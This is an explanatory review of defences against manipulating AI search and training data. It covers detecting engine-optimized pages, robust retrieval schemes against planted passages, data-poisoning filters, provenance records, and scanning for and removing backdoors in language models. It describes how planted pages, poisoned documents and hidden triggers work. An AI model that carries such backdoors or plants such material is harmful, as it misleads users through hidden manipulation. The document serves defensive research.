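Software can also look for signs of GEO in the text itself. For *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built GEOFlagBench, a test with 3,200 pages on health, finance, technology and travel. Of these, 1,200 were ordinary pages: human-written ones from before October 2022, copies in which AI had only improved the grammar, and articles that AI had written from summaries. The researchers made the other 2,000 by applying eight families of GEO methods to human-written and AI-written pages.

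They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of optimized pages a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1, but a detector that flagged every page in their test would have scored 0.770. The best existing method, based on how often words and word pairs appear, scored 0.880. The table shows the share of pages that each of four detectors caught for three kinds of optimization.

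| Detector | Explicit commands or sales claims | Light rewriting | Optimized by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 91% | 42% | 70% |
| Pangram | 100% | 77% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 15% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 27% | 7% |

A filter based on Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, would penalize a small business for using a chatbot to write an honest page. The published scores imply that Pangram flagged 97 of 120 ordinary pages written by AI, but only 10 of 240 that people had originally written.

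Chu and colleagues reduced this problem by training a detector on two versions of each page. The detector had to score the second version higher by a set margin if it had undergone GEO, and about the same if AI had only polished the grammar. Since both versions have the same original author, the detector can't distinguish them by authorship. This training raised the detector's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944. By the same kind of calculation, it caught 552 of 602 optimized pages and wrongly flagged 16 of 360 ordinary ones, 14 of which AI had written.

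The team then ran the detector on 10,095 live pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them. Nobody knows which of these pages had really undergone GEO, but the error rates from the benchmark allow a rough correction. If $p$ is the true share, then:

$$0.089=0.917\,p+0.044\,(1-p)$$

This gives a $p$ of about 5%, so almost half of the flagged pages were false alarms. In a second test with different pages, the detector wrongly flagged only 3 of 281 ordinary ones. At that lower error rate, the estimate stays near 9%. The true figure depends partly on how many of the live pages were AI-written.

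The share of pages flagged rose from 7.0% for those last modified in 2024 to 16.4% for those last modified in 2026. GEO is probably spreading, but some of the increase may come from growth in AI writing, which the detector is more likely to flag by mistake. Only about a fifth of the pages had a usable date.

A flag also doesn't show whether a page is true. The detector could pass a plainly written article containing Halvern's invented noise test, yet flag a rival's page that reports a genuine test but has undergone GEO. Chu and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to inform people, not to block pages automatically.

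### Answering from each passage separately

AI search normally gives the model all the retrieved pages at once, so a single planted page can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can then corrupt only one of the separate answers.

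Suppose someone asks whether Halvern or a rival makes the quieter dehumidifier. The search returns ten passages, two of which Halvern has planted. For a question with fixed options, the system takes a majority vote. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up among the eight other passages, and $k'$ is the number of planted ones, the leading answer is certain to win when:

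$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

The two planted passages can add at most two votes to the runner-up, so the rival needs a lead of more than two.

| Other passages (rival–Halvern) | Rival's lead | Vote with both planted passages | Is the rival certain to win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–2 | 4 | 6–4 | Yes |
| 5–3 | 2 | 5–5 | No |
| 4–4 | 0 | 4–6 | No |

The guarantee in the first row holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if Halvern knows exactly how the system works. But the majority can still be wrong. If six of the other eight websites had copied Halvern's noise test in good faith, Halvern would lead 6–2 before its planted passages were counted, and the vote would protect the false answer as firmly as it had protected the true one. The twenty Pravda sites that repeated one Belgian radio station's story would create this kind of majority. To prevent this, a system would have to count independent origins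 instead of pages.

Voting doesn't work well when answers are free text, because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest". RobustRAG can instead pick out keywords that recur across the separate answers and have the model write a final answer from those alone. With the default settings for short answers, if all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword needs to appear in only two of those answers, so two planted passages can be enough to get one included. Raising the threshold would keep their keyword out but also discard correct details that few pages mention.

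Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on passages from Google Search, assuming that one passage in ten was corrupt. With Mistral 7B, a small model, it answered 81% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly when there was no attack, and was guaranteed to answer 71% correctly under attack. For short free-text answers with the keyword method, the figures were 71% and 38%. Simulated attacks on question answering succeeded up to 97% of the time against an ordinary system, but no more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG.

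The guaranteed share falls to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupt. In the first PoisonedRAG experiment, nearly all the retrieved texts were planted, so this defence would not have helped. Answering with the defence also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. It is poorly suited to questions that need facts from several pages, such as a price from one and a noise level from another.

### Keeping the pages that agree

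*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which pages to keep. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked pages if two groups are the same size. It then gives the full text of those pages to the first model, so the final answer loses less detail.

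The researchers prove that if at most a fifth of the pages are planted, the chance of a planted page getting through shrinks rapidly as the number of pages grows. Two planted passages out of ten is within this limit, but the proof also requires a large enough number of pages and a contradiction checker that makes few mistakes. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one.

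The method also removes a planted page only if that page contradicts the others. Shen and colleagues argue that it will, because the attacker wants an answer that honest pages wouldn't give. This is convincing when someone asks which machine is quietest, but less so when they ask for several quiet machines, because a page recommending Halvern doesn't contradict one recommending a rival. The Cornell team's planted comments worked in much the same way, by adding one more name to a report.

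*GuardRAG* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach by treating close agreement as suspicious. It groups retrieved pages by similarity and removes groups that look coordinated. This could stop many near-identical articles that would win a vote. But the pattern may be too weak to detect when only a few pages are planted, and the method may remove legitimate pages that agree because they are correct.

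*ShieldRAG* (2026) adds a second search. It rewrites the question around each possible answer and looks for more evidence, leaving out the pages that produced that answer. This could expose a claim that rests on one page, but the second search may also return planted pages. For the Apollo-9 wristband, that search could easily have found more of the insider's articles.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that combining answers often relies on planted text being in the minority, while filtering relies on it standing out. In a data void, both assumptions may fail. If a seller wrote every available page about a product, combining those pages cannot produce independent evidence. Lian recommends that AI systems avoid drawing definite conclusions from a single source in high-risk areas such as medicine, finance and major purchases. That seems the most sensible response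 to a data void, but the system would still have to recognize when many pages come from one source.

### What users can check

Citations let users inspect a source, but the source's own citations are often hard to verify. Chu and colleagues checked 6,663 citations on the live pages that their detector had flagged. They rated 69% as hard to verify, nearly always because the cited publisher had little accountability and rarely because the page was unavailable. The share was 74% for flagged pages that Gemini returned and 46% for those from Google Search. A user who checks Halvern's article might find a link that seems to support the noise test but leads to another self-published page. The rating doesn't mean that the cited claims are false.

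Some answers give users nothing to check. According to *Synthetic Sources?*, about one in nine responses to health questions had no citations.

Lian suggests watching for unusual certainty about a new brand, especially if several chatbots describe it in nearly the same words. Other warning signs are repeated promotional phrases and citations that lead only to marketing articles quoting each other. This is good advice for an expensive purchase, but people use AI search largely to avoid this kind of checking.

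Labels would require less effort, but the ones Wen and colleagues propose would miss hidden promotion. The Beijing Youth Daily found that most major Chinese AI products had strengthened their source notices and risk warnings, but it gave no evidence of how users responded. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to help someone with a cancelled flight decide whether a phone number is real. A link next to the number to the airline's own contact page would let them compare the two.

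## Curation and provenance of training data

Better source selection can keep a planted page out of an answer, but it can't change what a model already learned during training. To protect against manipulation through training data, developers have to keep planted text out of the corpus or find its effects in the finished model.

### Hashes for listed files

When a dataset lists images by their web addresses, someone who buys a lapsed domain can replace the images hosted there. To detect such changes, the dataset's publisher lists a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one pixel does. The download software discards any image that no longer matches its hash.

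A hash reveals any change made to an image after the publisher computed the hash, but not a replacement made earlier. Hashes also protect only people who check them. Carlini and colleagues found that two face datasets already came with hashes, but for each dataset only one of the six most popular download scripts checked them. The researchers therefore added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought.

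The check can discard usable data because images often change for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing them. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, most of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker could design an image to fool it.

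### Snapshots that are harder to time

If Wikipedia's software copied articles into its snapshots in random order over 24 hours, nobody could time a false edit to just before the copying. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of malicious edits missing the snapshot would be about:

$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx90\%$$

Random order would still let in about 10% of edits, more than the 6.5% the team estimated for well-timed edits without this defence. But the 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, while the 10% is an average raised by a few long-lived edits, so the figures don't show how much random order would help.

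Delaying the release of snapshots looks more promising. About half of reversions come within five minutes of the edit, and 90% within a day. If Wikipedia held a snapshot for a day and applied its editors' corrections to the saved copy, only about a tenth of the vandalism that editors eventually revert would remain. Wikipedia would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors, or attackers could use the delay to delete accurate text.

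Neither method catches a plausible falsehood that no editor notices, and both work less well for articles that get little attention and for languages with few moderators. They are also little help with Common Crawl, where most pages have no editors checking them and change constantly for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues consider trusting only material that appears on many websites, but the Pravda network's copied stories would pass that test.

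### Why ordinary filters pass planted text

Developers built quality classifiers and deduplication to remove poor writing and repetition, so these tools can miss planted text that a language model has written in fluent, varied prose. Hu and colleagues planted documents that looked like ordinary technical writing. They say a filter would have to catch nearly all such documents, because a small number can be enough to manipulate a model.

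Suppose someone plants 2,500 documents among the 9.7 billion that remained after Olmo 3's deduplication. A filter that catches 90% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would leave 250 planted documents, which was enough to create a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. The filter would also discard about 97 million legitimate documents to remove 2,250 planted ones.

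Filters have failed even where planted text was much more concentrated. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. It tested filters that look for unusual examples and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions caught none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect, and missed more than half of them.

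*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed a disguised attack on fine-tuning data, even when the defender knew how the attack worked. Most of the datasets consisted entirely of planted examples, and the attack's effect depended on the planted share. The result is therefore more worrying for companies that get fine-tuning data from outsiders than for those that train on a web crawl.

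A filter may work better if it looks for patterns across a whole dataset instead of judging each example alone. *TraceGuard* (2026) does this for images with captions, on the reasoning that planted examples must share something to have a combined effect on the model. It suppressed a range of attacks in 19 set-ups and kept more clean data than some other filters. But it flagged harmless examples in datasets that contained no planted ones, and an attacker who knows about the filter might get around it.

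### Treating comments and known sites differently

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, proposed three changes to curation pipelines but tested none. Another option is to block known propaganda sites. DFRLab has shown that their pages are easy to find in Common Crawl but did not test how removing them would affect a model.

| Measure | Planted text it could stop | What it would miss |
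|---|---|---|
| Remove comments or filter them separately | Comments on other people's pages | Whole pages written by an attacker |
| Use fewer pages where anyone can post | Comments and some forum posts | Text on an attacker's own site |
| Compare copies from different crawls | Comments added to old pages | Text on newly crawled pages |
| Block known propaganda sites | Pages on those sites | Copies on other sites |

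Removing comments would be the most thorough defense against planted comments, but on a forum it would remove the content itself. Filtering comments separately from the article would lose less. It would also keep a bad comment from passing a whole-page filter just because it appears below a long, well-written article.

Using fewer pages open to public posting would make an attack harder but still possible. If a developer kept only one in ten pages with comment sections, an attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts, instead of 190,000, to get 250 planted comments into the corpus. The developer would also lose nine in ten of the pages without planted comments.

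Comparing crawls would flag pages that have gained comments since the previous copy. But active discussions gain comments all the time, so a flag would only be a reason to inspect the page more closely. Pages crawled for the first time, about a third of Common Crawl's August 2026 release, have no earlier copy to compare with.

Graf and colleagues also suggest that websites require accounts, look for repetitive comments and limit how fast people can post. WordPress runs most of the comment sections they found, so a change to its default settings could affect a large part of the web.

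### Removing a known topic

Filtering can work well when developers know what they want to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They first searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with at least two of the terms could then go to a small classifier, which separated dangerous material from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

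The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. When questions about the removed topic came without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards applied after training.

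This is strong evidence that a change to pretraining data can have a lasting effect with little computation, but some text was lost. The two filtered models used only the word list for the main part of pretraining, without the classifier's second check, and this removed 8.42% of the documents. Standard tests showed no damage, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such tests might miss some.

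They also knew much more about their target than someone looking for planted text would. They took the search terms from 24,453 papers on the subject and trained the classifier on expert-labelled examples. Text about dangerous viruses has a distinctive vocabulary, but an article with an invented noise test by Halvern, the fictional dehumidifier maker, uses the same words as an honest review. If a developer removed everything about dehumidifiers, the model would know nothing about them and would depend more on whatever it retrieved.

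Missing a few documents also matters less when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a whole subject than when the aim is to prevent a backdoor. Those few documents would probably teach the model only fragments of the subject, whereas a few hundred could be enough to teach it a backdoor.

Filtering the training data does not stop a model from using information it retrieves. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the filtered models' input, the models used it successfully. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn without any particular set of facts. If they are right, filtering could keep out a specific false claim, provided someone could find the documents containing it, but would do less against a general bias.

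### What a verified source proves

If a text shows no sign of manipulation, its source may be more useful to examine than its content. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the provenance of pretraining data (the record of where it came from) as part of an agent's security. They recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous text.

The Content Credentials standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is one way to record where content came from. A publisher uses a secret key to sign a hash of the content together with details such as who made it and when. Anyone can then check that the holder of that key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since.

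Credentials suit photographs and videos better than text, because anyone can copy or paraphrase a paragraph without its signature. A curation pipeline also drops the signature when it extracts the words from a page, so a developer would need to check the signature first and store the result with the text. A missing credential is weak evidence of manipulation, since most honest web pages don't have one.

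A valid credential doesn't show that a claim is true. Halvern could sign its article, and the signature would correctly show that Halvern published the invented noise test. If a newspaper's software signed whole pages automatically, it would also sign any planted comments on them. Fraudsters who broke into a university's website might get their forged support pages signed the same way. A credential would still help a developer detect an impostor that copies a newspaper's name, or remove everything from a publisher the developer no longer trusts.

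A developer that licenses training data has a supplier it can hold responsible, but licensed material can still contain planted text. Reddit's agreements with AI companies cover posts by anonymous users, and a news archive may include sponsored articles.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary, companies name the large public datasets and the crawlers they used. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content supplied, though small companies can give a shorter list.

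Such a list might reveal a large propaganda site. The Pravda network's English-language site has about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, far more than most websites, so it could well rank in the top tenth if its pages survived filtering. One article on Halvern's small website probably wouldn't appear. If someone planted a comment under a news story, the list would show only the newspaper's domain. The template also has no question about how companies screen for planted text.

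O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Leading companies may have better defences than they disclose, since a detailed description would help attackers, but outsiders can't confirm this.

DFRLab says that smaller developers and those that release their models' weights are less likely to screen data rigorously, but it offers no survey to support this. Some of these developers do screen carefully, as TildeOpen's did for the Pravda network.

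Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes in each dataset. The log would show whether everyone received the same version, even if the publisher was dishonest or hacked. It wouldn't help if that version already contained planted text.

### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A developer that can't guarantee clean data can examine the trained model instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for three signs of a backdoor. First, when a trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. Second, the model tends to reproduce pieces of the text that planted the backdoor. Third, incomplete or slightly wrong versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor.

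The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorized text, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they produce signs of a backdoor. It works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

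The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. A model may memorize varied documents scattered through a huge pretraining corpus less well, which would leave less for the scanner to find. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 fine-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that a defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not know the trigger. Their best method tried about 24,000 short pieces of text and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

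These results are less encouraging than they look, because the researchers always included the real trigger among the candidates, and real defenders couldn't be sure of doing so. If the trigger combined two pieces from the same pool, there would be 24,000², or 576 million, ordered pairs to try. Other texts also produced the behaviour in some models because those models were easy to manipulate. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of these false leads by measuring how each text affected the model's internal processing.

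Finding something close to a backdoor's trigger may be enough to justify further investigation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose trigger was a special marker containing the word "deployment". The method produced similar words and phrases. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

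Planted opinions are harder to search for. In one part of their test, Hughes and colleagues trained models to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person's name came up, which is close to what a propagandist or a rival company might want. In the most successful version for each model, between 55% and 100% of relevant answers were negative. An investigator who suspected a particular name could ask the model about it, but nobody can check every person and product.

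### Tracing an answer to its training text

Suppose a model without search tells someone that Halvern makes the quietest dehumidifier, and the model's developer wants to know why. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of tokens of a model's training data for long passages that appear word for word in its output.

The tool can quickly show whether a suspicious sentence appears in the training data, but the developer of a commercial model would have to run something similar itself, because outsiders don't have the data. A match doesn't prove that a particular document caused the answer, since the same words may appear in many documents. If the model learned Halvern's claim from a hundred differently worded articles and phrased it differently from all of them, the tool might find no useful match.

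Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, they estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training document had counted slightly more. The standard formula is:

$$I(z,a)=-\nabla L(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is the training document, $a$ is the answer, and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient $\nabla L$ describes how that loss responds to small changes in the model's weights, and $H$ describes how sharply the overall training loss curves around the final weights. A negative score means that giving the document more weight during training would have made the answer more likely.

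This method can connect an answer with a document that uses different words. But scoring each of several billion documents would take a great deal of computation, and large models require approximations. The formula also describes a very small change to one document's weight. If a thousand planted articles each contributed a little, their individual scores might not stand out, and the effect of removing them all could differ from the sum of their scores.

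### Removing what a model has learned

No method is reliable enough to replace full retraining once harmful content has affected a model's weights. However, researchers have weakened some planted behaviours without retraining, so DFRLab's claim that full retraining is the only remedy is too strong.

Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a model, hoping that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network. This partly worked for backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. Deleting half of certain components reduced compliance from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made answers negative, the same amount of pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge, but heavier pruning raised the success rate to between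 61% and 81%. Pruning therefore seems a poor way to remove a planted opinion.

Developers may be able to remove a backdoor more precisely when they know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. The researchers identified internal features linked to the trigger and could suppress the switch by turning some of them off. However, some features that reliably detected the trigger did not control the switch, so a developer could disable the wrong features and leave the backdoor working.

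Targeted latent adversarial training can be used against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour, then trains the model not to produce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, and that ordinary safety training was unreliable.

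A behaviour that seems to have disappeared may also return. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with ones that had learned the dangerous biology and then been trained to suppress it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models unchanged. A company that customized a repaired model could therefore accidentally restore a planted behaviour, though this experiment didn't test backdoors.

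Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does, because neither clean data nor complete removal is certain. A system can run an agent's commands in an isolated environment, limit its permissions and ask the user to confirm risky steps. These measures could stop a backdoor that runs an attacker's software, even if nobody knows the trigger. They wouldn't stop a model from recommending Halvern, because recommending products is normal for a chatbot.

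### Smaller languages and open projects

Strict curation is most harmful for languages with little text online. A developer that kept only text from well-known publishers could lose much of the available text in these languages, and in some cases would end up with a larger share from government-controlled outlets. Looser rules would leave a small corpus more exposed to planted text. Paying speakers of these languages to review sources would probably work better than applying a filter designed for English, but it would cost more.

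The open projects Olmo and FineWeb publish their sources and filters, which lets an attacker test planted text in advance. The advantage looks small so far, since feedback from the filters did not significantly help the comments planted by Graf and colleagues to survive. The same openness allowed researchers to search FineWeb for state media articles and pages from crawler traps. Outsiders cannot make similar checks on the leading AI companies' training data.
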